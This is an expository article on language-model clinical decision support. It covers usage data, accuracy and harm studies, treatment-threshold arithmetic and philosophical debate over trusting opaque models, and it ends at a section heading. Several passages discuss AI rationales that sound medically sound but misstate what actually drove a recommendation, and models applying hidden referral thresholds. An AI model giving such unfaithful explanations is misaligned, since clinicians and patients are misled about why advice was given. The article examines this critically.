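# Language model treatment recommendations in healthcare: accuracy, right reasons and when clinicians should override

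## What do language models recommend to clinicians, and what can clinicians see of the reasons?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as which test to order, which drug to give or whether to admit them. Clinics have used it for many years, mostly as alerts that appear when a patient's record meets some fixed condition. Newer tools run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They can take a doctor's notes or a typed question and write a recommendation in ordinary prose, usually with reasons. American clinicians adopted these tools very quickly between 2024 and 2026, and philosophers and regulators have joined doctors in debating how far to trust them. Much of the debate is about the stated reasons, which can persuade a clinician even when they had little to do with how the model produced the recommendation.

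### How notes become a recommendation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until it predicts well which words come next. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, conclude that the output does not come from genuine understanding or reasoning. That is a strong claim, and more contentious than the basic mechanics. They acknowledge that newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, partly correct this weakness.

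Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult and studied it with OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When the clinician finishes typing in a key field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another field, the software sends the current record to a model (GPT-4o in the version they studied). The prompt also includes facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines and worked examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a rationale for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic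 from the prescription.

Penda already had an older system, a set of decision trees built into the record in 2019 and 2020 that produced reminders for some common conditions. People had written every branch, so anyone could trace a reminder to its rule. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was doing other quality work at the same time. But the trees covered little of what a primary care clinician sees in a day, and rules are slow to write. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) attributes the expense of writing them to repeated rounds between developers and clinicians, whose main job is patient care.

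Unlike a rule-based system, a language model can work with free text that no rule-writer anticipated, a difference that *A roadmap for medical large language models* also notes. But no one can trace its alerts back to a written condition, as they can with a rule. Penda's staff changed which cases got yellow or red alerts by rewording the prompt and adding examples. They wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red far too often at first, and the staff loosened that instruction because clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them (alert fatigue).

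A risk score is a formula that takes a fixed set of measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and gives a probability, such as the chance of a heart attack within ten years. The clinician then decides what to do. The software that presents a score may explain little about it. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* lists eleven questions a clinician might have about a risk score, and existing interfaces answered only one, what the patient's risk was. But if the formula is published, clinicians can look it up. A language model has no comparable formula to consult, and it recommends an action rather than just giving a probability.

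The source of a model's medical knowledge also matters. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models in Mainz on the cases of 17 cancer patients. A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a treatment. The models received the same information as the board, including tumour stage, imaging and pathology reports, and previous treatment. The prompt told them to follow German guidelines first, but nobody supplied the guidelines, so the models cited sources from memory. Many commercial tools instead use retrieval, in which the software first searches a library of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A clinician can then, at least in principle, read the same passages.

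### Who asks, and about what

The largest body of evidence on use comes from one company's records. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a librarians' review of the product of the same name, describes a website and app where clinicians type a question, with case details if needed, and get a summary of research with linked references. It is free for verified clinicians in the United States and Canada because advertising pays for it.

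Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study of this platform, *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, in JAMA on October 15, 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the questions and diagnosis for 13.9%.

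Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study covered 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent about 271 million questions. Physicians in their first ten years after graduation used OpenEvidence most relative to their numbers. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, according to Jeannot's French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026). Physicians asked how to treat a patient more than twice as often as they asked what the patient had. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the study, told NBC News that doctors typically describe a patient's condition, profile and other illnesses, then ask "what's the right treatment?" (excerpted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*).

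Many clinicians also asked about matters outside their own specialty. These made up 35% of questions in one field and as much as 88% in emergency medicine. Jeannot concludes that doctors often use the tool where they are least able to check its answer.

Patel and colleagues measured use, but not whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company, and a language model sorted the questions into categories. Some independent evidence supports the broad pattern.

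The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who described their practice, 72% used at least one AI application in it. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

OpenEvidence's competitors include a new chatbot from UpToDate, a long-established reference work for doctors, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald. Some newer tools also read the patient's chart. Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026) describes a test of one such tool, ClinicalKey AI, by 56 clinicians at four sites. The test has so far produced usefulness ratings but no data on patient outcomes. Clinicians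 using a chart-reading tool no longer choose which facts go into the question, so they may not know which facts shaped the answer.

### What "transparency" can mean

People use the word transparency for at least five separate things, and a clinician may have one of them without the others.

The most basic disclosure is that someone used AI at all. A clinician who typed the question already knows this, but the patient often does not. For example, according to ReachMD, patients in a randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya did not see the interface.

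Clinicians could judge a tool before relying on it if companies disclosed its training data and test results. Martyniuk and McNeil had to rely on company statements to work out what OpenEvidence was trained on. The chief executive has confirmed training on the full text of the New England Journal of Medicine, but they could not establish whether the company also trained on full text from other publishers that license content to it. A good test score may also come from a model the clinician is no longer using, because, as Moëll and Sand Aronsson point out, companies change the model behind a chat window without making the version clear.

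OpenEvidence mainly offers cited sources, which are useful because clinicians can open them, but on their own they are limited evidence that an answer is right. When Martyniuk and McNeil put the same question about cervical screening to the tool's in-depth report feature twice, a month apart, the first answer had 13 references and the second had 23. According to Jeannot's summary, the editorial that accompanied the JAMA study warns that a reference does not guarantee that the tool has read the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. Models can also cite papers that do not exist, a risk that *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* raises for cancer care.

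A written rationale is the text a model writes to give reasons for its recommendation, like the one AI Consult attaches to each colour. It can be a single line or a long step-by-step argument, which researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers have to test whether the rationale matches what drove the answer.

Language models are black boxes, meaning that no clinician can usefully follow the computation from the notes to the recommendation, even with the model's parameters available. Buhr and colleagues had both of their models, including the parameters, on an ordinary notebook computer in the hospital, but the tumour board still had to judge the advice by reading it.

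At the bedside, a clinician normally sees the recommendation, some written reasons and, with search-based tools, a list of links. Clinicians less often have good information about how the model was trained and tested. The law partly determines how much a clinician must be able to check.

### Some terms, and one patient

In an invented case, a woman has a bladder infection and poor kidney function. The model recommends the antibiotic cefalexin, and its rationale is that her kidney function is too poor for nitrofurantoin, a common alternative.

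That is a plausible explanation, meaning one that a clinician finds convincing, because nitrofurantoin does work badly in patients with poor kidney function. It is a faithful explanation only if the kidney result in fact produced the recommendation. Suppose the model would also have recommended cefalexin to a woman with healthy kidneys, because the clinic's prompt lists that drug first. The rationale would then be medically sound, but it would misstate why the model recommended the drug, and the clinician could not tell this from the screen.

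Suppose an old letter in her file records a severe allergic reaction to cefalexin. If her doctor finds the letter and prescribes something else, this is an override, a decision to reject or change what the model recommends. Signing the prescription without looking at her allergies, because the tool is usually right, would show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice with too little checking. The Mainz tumour board guarded against this by reaching its own decision before seeing the models' advice.

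Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor does both by refusing cefalexin for this woman and accepting it for the next patient, who needs it and has no allergy. Rejecting all advice would not be appropriate either. In an early version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, Penda's reviewers found many cases where clinicians had ignored correct, usable feedback.

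### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes depend on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether there is time to check before acting. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical case in which the harm is severe and permanent and time is short. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with unusual chest pain and slight changes on the heart tracing, and types the symptoms into a general-purpose model. The model ranks muscular pain and anxiety as most probable because those are the common patterns in its training data. The doctor puts off the blood test for heart damage, so the heart attack is diagnosed late, and the heart muscle lost in the meantime does not grow back.

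Tumour boards also make severe and often irreversible decisions, but in Mainz between 8 and 12 specialists were in the room to catch an error. Emergency doctors seldom have that support, and they ask a larger share of their questions outside their own specialty than other doctors do. The stakes are usually lower for the bladder infection, where a poor choice of antibiotic tends to mean a second prescription. But if the patient has the allergy, the same recommendation could kill her. The stakes therefore depend on the patient and the circumstances, so a tool cannot have one fixed risk label.

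Time also affects how the tools are designed. Penda chose a fast model because late advice was of little use. At first it ran the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

In one of the Mainz cases, a model recommended radiotherapy solely because of the resection status, which records whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumour. Radiotherapy was correct, but the tumour's stage already required it regardless of resection status. On the model's stated reasoning, another patient with the same stage and a complete resection might go without radiotherapy. Is accuracy enough if the first patient would have received the correct treatment? If not, what would the right reasons have been, and how could anyone establish that a model had relied on them? When should a clinician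 override a model that shows a sound recommendation with a faulty rationale?

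## Does a high accuracy score show that a model gives good treatment advice?

Language models now do very well on accuracy, and in several recent comparisons they were right more often than doctors. Most of those comparisons tested diagnosis, and most counted every mistake equally. Treatment advice is harder to score because some mistakes do far more harm than others and more than one plan may be acceptable for the same patient.

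### Models against physicians

The best comparison on real patients comes from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 patients at three stages: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to the hospital. At each stage, two OpenAI models and two senior internal medicine doctors read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other senior doctors scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

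The stronger of the two models was o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. These are the shares of lists that scored 4 or 5:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It correctly diagnosed 51 patients at that stage, compared with 42 for the better of the two physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

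The blinding seems to have worked in the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). Software reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out the abbreviations, so that style would not reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. When asked to guess, one rater answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

This is good evidence that the diagnostic skill is real. The notes were as messy as hospital notes usually are, and newer models have since overtaken o1. But according to the preprint, the team sampled only patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The study therefore cannot show how well o1 would have identified people who could safely go home, which is a large part of what emergency doctors decide. It also compared o1 with only two doctors, who were reading about patients they could not examine.

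Other comparisons had similar results. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. It also reports that a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, and at lower cost, although those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

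There is less evidence on treatment. Brodeur and colleagues tested an early version of o1 on five written cases with questions about what to do next, and its median score was 89%. Physicians using ordinary resources scored a median of 34%, and those using GPT-4 scored 41%. The physicians' answers came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which recruited 92 physicians in 2023 and 2024.

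A 55-point gap is large enough to raise doubts about the marking. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (allenlimd), a reply to the paper, argues that the gap cannot be clearly attributed to the model being better. The graders used a rubric, which tends to favour whoever lists the largest number of reasonable actions. A model can easily write a long list, whereas a doctor may stop after the two or three actions that matter. Five cases is also a very small sample.

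Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but that this does not mean deploying one would make a difference to patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency room task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, and that nobody in the study was managing a patient.

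### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each advise on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an emergency. Each model gives correct advice for 900 patients, an accuracy of 90%. In this example, a needless referral to hospital counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 50.

| | Needless referrals | Missed emergencies | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 90 + 500 = 590 |
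| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 + 2,500 = 2,550 |

Model B does more than four times as much harm as Model A. The figure of 50 is invented, but the ranking hardly depends on it. Model A makes 40 more needless referrals and Model B misses 40 more emergencies, so Model A does less harm as long as a missed emergency is even slightly worse than a needless referral.

Accuracy can even rank a more harmful option above a less harmful one. A rule that sent every patient to hospital would be right for only 100 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 10%. Model B is more accurate, but the rule's total harm would be 900, about a third of Model B's. No clinic should use this rule, and the harm of each needless referral would rise as the emergency department filled up.

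Another of the Boston team's experiments came close to measuring harmful errors directly. In 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that are dangerous to overlook, appeared on the list at first presentation. The early version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees. In the same set of cases, it far outscored the doctors on written reasoning, with full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups against 28 of 80 for the senior doctors. That large lead did not bring a clear lead in listing cannot-miss diagnoses, which matters more for safety, although with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real difference.

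### From a probability to a recommendation

To decide whether to treat a disease, a doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to have it, and also how much good the treatment would do if they have it and how much harm it would do if they don't.

Call the probability of disease p. Treating someone who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating someone who does not have it does harm H. On average, then, treating gains pB and loses (1 − p)H. It is worth doing when the gain is larger:

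pB > (1 − p)H

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(H + B) > H, and so

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this approach for doctors in 1975.

If a mild antibiotic does nine times as much good to an infected patient as it does harm to an uninfected one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a toxic drug does as much harm to a patient without the disease as it does good to a patient with it, the threshold is 50%. A patient with a 30% chance of disease should therefore get the antibiotic but not the toxic drug. The harm H and the benefit B also vary between patients. For the woman in the earlier example with a severe allergy to cefalexin, H is so large that even a high probability of infection would not justify that drug when others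 are available.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. In Moëll and Sand Aronsson's chest pain case, the model may have been correct to rank a heart attack below muscular pain and anxiety, since most chest pain is not a heart attack. Its mistake was to put off the blood test. A needless blood test does very little harm and catching a heart attack early does a great deal of good, so testing is worthwhile once the chance of a heart attack reaches perhaps 1 or 2%. The changes on this patient's heart tracing put his risk well above that.

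A language model that writes "start the antibiotic" has in effect already applied a threshold, usually without anyone having stated how it should weigh the two harms. (The probability can mislead too: one well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been treating them more intensively.)

A bad recommendation may come from a poor estimate of the probability or from a poor threshold. A study of emergency triage separated these two causes. Earlier in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written cases, and it sent fewer than half of the clear emergencies to an emergency department. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. The model seemed not to have recognised the emergencies.

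In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to ask each model, in separate conversations, how probable it was that the patient needed emergency care and whether the patient should go now. By comparing the answers across hundreds of cases, they could infer the probability threshold each model appeared to use when recommending emergency care. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, and the more capable GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5.

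All the models recognised urgency well. Given one patient with an emergency and one without, they assigned the higher probability to the emergency at least 95% of the time. Their referral decisions varied much more. ChatGPT Health referred 48% of the emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients, so it looks rather like Model B. By default, the other models that Yamin and colleagues compared with it referred 94 to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly referred 12 to 28% of the other patients.

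When the researchers then told the models that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly half. At ten to one, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

Needless referrals did not go up when this happened, although lowering a threshold normally brings more false alarms. This suggests that the default decisions were inconsistent as well as too reluctant. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with ChatGPT Health, which caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same low rate of false alarms. The threshold therefore explains much of the failure, but not all of it.

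There are other reasons for caution. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis were four cases, each of which the original researchers had written in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. On a wider set that counted borderline cases as emergencies, the models' ranking was somewhat worse, at 88 to 94% for the high-reasoning versions. The version of ChatGPT Health that failed the original test is no longer available, so nobody can retest it.

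The default threshold differs between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model, so a supplier that swaps one for another could change how many patients a clinic sends to hospital without anyone intending it. Stating the priorities in the prompt helps with some models more than others. GPT-5.4 followed them closely, the Claude models shifted in the right direction but too little, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed.

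A clinician also can't simply ask the model for a probability and apply the formula by hand, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Among patients to whom a model gave a 20% chance of an emergency, for example, the share who actually had one could be quite different. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a modest sample of its own cases and use them to set the cut-off.

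### Exam questions and consultations

Many published accuracy figures come from exam questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, but calls such scores a poor proxy for clinical safety. In a clinic, somebody has to pick out the relevant facts and come up with options that include the right one, whereas an exam question already provides both.

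In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues tested how much DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B rely on the answer options. They replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". Someone who knew why the original answer was right should still be able to see that the remaining options are wrong. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by between about 9 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1, and about 38.

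The models probably got some of the original answers right by recognising a familiar option. Ruling out every option is also harder than spotting a good one, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy. All six models are now old, and accuracy fell least for the two built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence of a similar weakness. It presents a benchmark by a largely Stanford and Harvard team, which has since revised it with 2026 models. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should have made no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the changed cases.

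NOHARM is much closer to practice than an exam. Its 100 basic cases come from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. The model writes a free-text plan, as the specialist would. The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do across the cases, and three physicians rated how much good or harm each would do. A plan loses marks for recommending something harmful (an error of commission) and for leaving out something the patient needed (an error of omission). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

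Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

That last figure matters to anyone who plans to catch errors by reading the advice carefully. A clinician can check a drug that the model recommends, but may not notice that the plan leaves out an urgent test, because everything the plan does include may be correct.

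Some of the errors were more visible. One patient with advanced melanoma had developed a rash, violent shivering and unstable blood pressure in reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, after other drugs to reduce the reaction.

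The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the plan exactly and added nothing, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as rates of real injury. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have supplied anyway. The overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. This is better than counting them equally, but the team chose those weights because they gave stable rankings, and someone who judged the harms differently would get different scores.

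The risk of harm from a model's advice also has to be compared with the risk from the alternatives. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any of the models. Doctors are a fairer comparison, because a doctor waiting for a specialist's reply is still caring for the patient. According to PPC Land, ten internal medicine physicians took part in an earlier version of the benchmark. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

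The revised version adds a randomised study of 101 physicians. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions the model had given them. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to the plan a patient receives.

A high accuracy score may not even predict how a model will rank on the next test. In NOHARM, the specialised clinical tools did better than general-purpose models. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 study in Nature Medicine that found the opposite: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool on every evaluation. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the software, so both may be right. A hospital choosing a product would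 want to know which test's cases were more like its own patients. Neither study followed patients to see how they fared, whereas the Kenyan trial of AI Consult counted treatment failures.

### Thorough plans and their cost

If omissions are the main danger, a model could avoid them by recommending more, but that might raise costs. In a study published in NEJM AI in October 2026, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave AI systems 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and asked for a plan for each. They then used 2026 Medicare rates to price the tests and referrals in the models' plans and in the treating physicians' own plans. The models' plans averaged $314 a visit, 3.2 times the physicians' $97, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The models also recommended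 nearly twice as many new medications as the physicians.

About half of the extra cost came from diagnostic tests and the rest from referrals. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that physicians had ordered no tests in 66.5% of the visits, and that the models added some in 45 to 79% of those, depending on the system. They usually added routine blood panels, such as a blood count, cholesterol or thyroid function. Telling the models to be careful with money narrowed the cost gap but did not close it, and the tools built for medicine recommended no less spending than the general chatbots.

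The same long plan could do well in NOHARM and badly in the NEJM AI comparison. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and ignore cost, so a blood test of slight value would lower a model's score little or not at all. In the NEJM AI comparison, the same test would add to the plan's measured cost. Both harm and cost are reasonable things to measure, but a health system that cares about both has to decide how much a small chance of catching something is worth. This is the treatment threshold again, with money included in H.

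The cost study cannot show whether the extra care would have done any good, because the researchers had no information on what later happened to the patients. It counts only the price of a test, whether the test would have found an early cancer or led to a pointless biopsy, and it leaves out the savings from an earlier diagnosis. The physicians' plans are also not a reliable standard of correct care. In nearly a fifth of the models' plans, the researchers found tests or orders that the guidelines support and the physician had left out. However, the physician had seen the patient and may have skipped a test for a reason not recorded in the note.

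## Can a reliable black box be trusted without an explanation?

A hospital could have good evidence that a model's advice is accurate, safe and affordable for its own patients, and still not know why the model gave any particular piece of advice. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think good test results are reason enough to rely on a black box, while others think clinicians also need some access to the reasons for its advice. Philosophers developed most of these arguments for systems that do one job, such as reading a scan or estimating a risk, so not all of the arguments apply to a language model.

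### The case for accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for testing over explanation in 2019. The opposing view is that an expert should be able to explain why a recommendation is sound, and that a program advising doctors should meet the same standard. Structural engineers can do this for a bridge, because they know what loads it has to bear and how its materials behave. London replied that medicine seldom has such complete knowledge. The argument has four steps:

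1. Doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than of how it works.
2. Plausible theories about how treatments work have led doctors to harm patients.
3. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will get worse care.
4. So, unless understanding the model brings some benefit that makes up for this, the hospital should pick the model that has done best in tests of the task it will perform.

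Doctors use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium for half a century to stabilise mood without a settled account of why it helps. But software may differ from drugs in ways that matter here. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator must control its possible failures. A drug trial also tests one substance at known doses, whereas a trial of software that recommends treatments tests many recommendations at once, and a good average result can hide bad advice for one group of patients.

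London's main example of a harmful theory is the one behind radical mastectomy. Surgeons believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop the trial early because more of them developed cancer and died than people who didn't take the supplements.

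These cases show that a convincing theory is no substitute for a trial, but they are weaker evidence against explaining a model. The surgeons had a false theory about cancer, whereas a doctor who asks what a model relied on is asking about the model, and the answer can be correct and useful even if nobody understands the disease. London separately worries that people given such answers will mistake a model's associations for causes. For example, one model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital, but a doctor can't learn from that link how to keep the patient well.

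London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal. Advice helps only if clinicians act on it, and people are more inclined to reject advice from a system they find opaque, even after seeing it perform well.

A less accurate model could lead to better decisions if doctors followed it more often, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose doctors alone make the right decision for 75% of patients. A black box is right for 95%, but doctors follow it only half the time, so they are right for 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85% of patients. A readable model is right for 90%, and doctors follow it 90% of the time, so they are right for 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 75 = 88.5%. This calculation assumes that doctors are no more likely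 to follow good advice than bad, and it shows only that such a reversal is possible.

Hospitals may not have to give up any accuracy to use a model that people can read. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such models often do about as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure.

London also asks for more than a high score. Each system should have named uses, as a drug has named conditions for which doctors may prescribe it. Developers should test it on several sets of data, then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure results that matter to patients. Such trials would answer much of the objection about doctors ignoring good advice, because they would show whether this happens in real clinics. By London's standard, comparing models with physicians on written cases is only an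 early stage of testing.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can justifiably believe a system's result, even if nobody can trace how the system produced it, as long as the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. This theory is called computational reliabilism, and Durán and Formanek first developed it for computer simulations. In Durán and Jongsma's example, an oncologist does not need to know how a program calculated a chemotherapy dose if there is good evidence that it reliably calculates the right doses.

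That evidence comes from four "reliability indicators":

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result depends on the core features of the model or is an artefact of some simplification in it.
- Track record: the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of such systems.
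- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán and Formanek define reliability by comparing two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results were good by luck)

This explains why a good record counts for more when it comes from a sound process. But the inequality does not set a minimum for the probability on the left. How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A program could satisfy the inequality and still get one chemotherapy dose in ten wrong, which no hospital would accept.

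Language models have a mixed record on these indicators. They have plenty of validation results, but their sensitivity to irrelevant details in NOHARM is evidence against their robustness. Each version has been in use for only a short time, even though language models as a group have a long record of use. Reliability also varies between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma mention IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

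They also argue against making transparency the test. Suppose a second program reports which features of a mole led a black box to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor needs a reason to believe that report. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem with it, and adding a third opaque program would not solve it. This is a good argument against accepting an explanation just because it looks convincing. It does not apply to a model simple enough for people to read directly, and people can sometimes test an explanation without looking inside either program. If the report attributes the diagnosis to the mole's colour, a researcher can alter the colour in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

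### From belief to action

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a justified belief is enough to justify a treatment. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Two doctors who believe the prediction and put safety first may still disagree about what to do. One starts antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

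Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, agree that belief and action need separate justification, but doubt that the two can be separated in medicine. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the patient and doctor cannot see that judgement, they cannot discuss it, and the patient's consent is less informed than it appears.

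Yamin and colleagues' triage study shows that this is a real problem, because the models used unstated referral thresholds. The researchers inferred those thresholds from the models' answers alone, so hidden value judgements can be found without looking inside a model. However, a patient who receives a single recommendation has no way to find them.

A reliable system can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still overdiagnoses severe cancer in that area. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and the mistake is hard to spot because the patients seem to have been treated successfully. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose it. Aspirin does not have this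 problem because it keeps working the same way.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, accept that how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions is still an open question. They treat trust as a matter of degree and allow for further indicators, such as a measure of the system's uncertainty. They say doctors must at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, though they don't expect doctors to be programmers.

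These replies make the theory more plausible but less definite. A doctor can learn from it that more evidence of reliability justifies more trust, but not how much evidence a chemotherapy dose requires. The theory's position on transparency also remains unclear. As Véliz and colleagues noticed, the original article at one point calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The response repeats that the theory does not require examining how the algorithm works, but it does not explain the earlier remark.

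### The pneumonia patients with asthma

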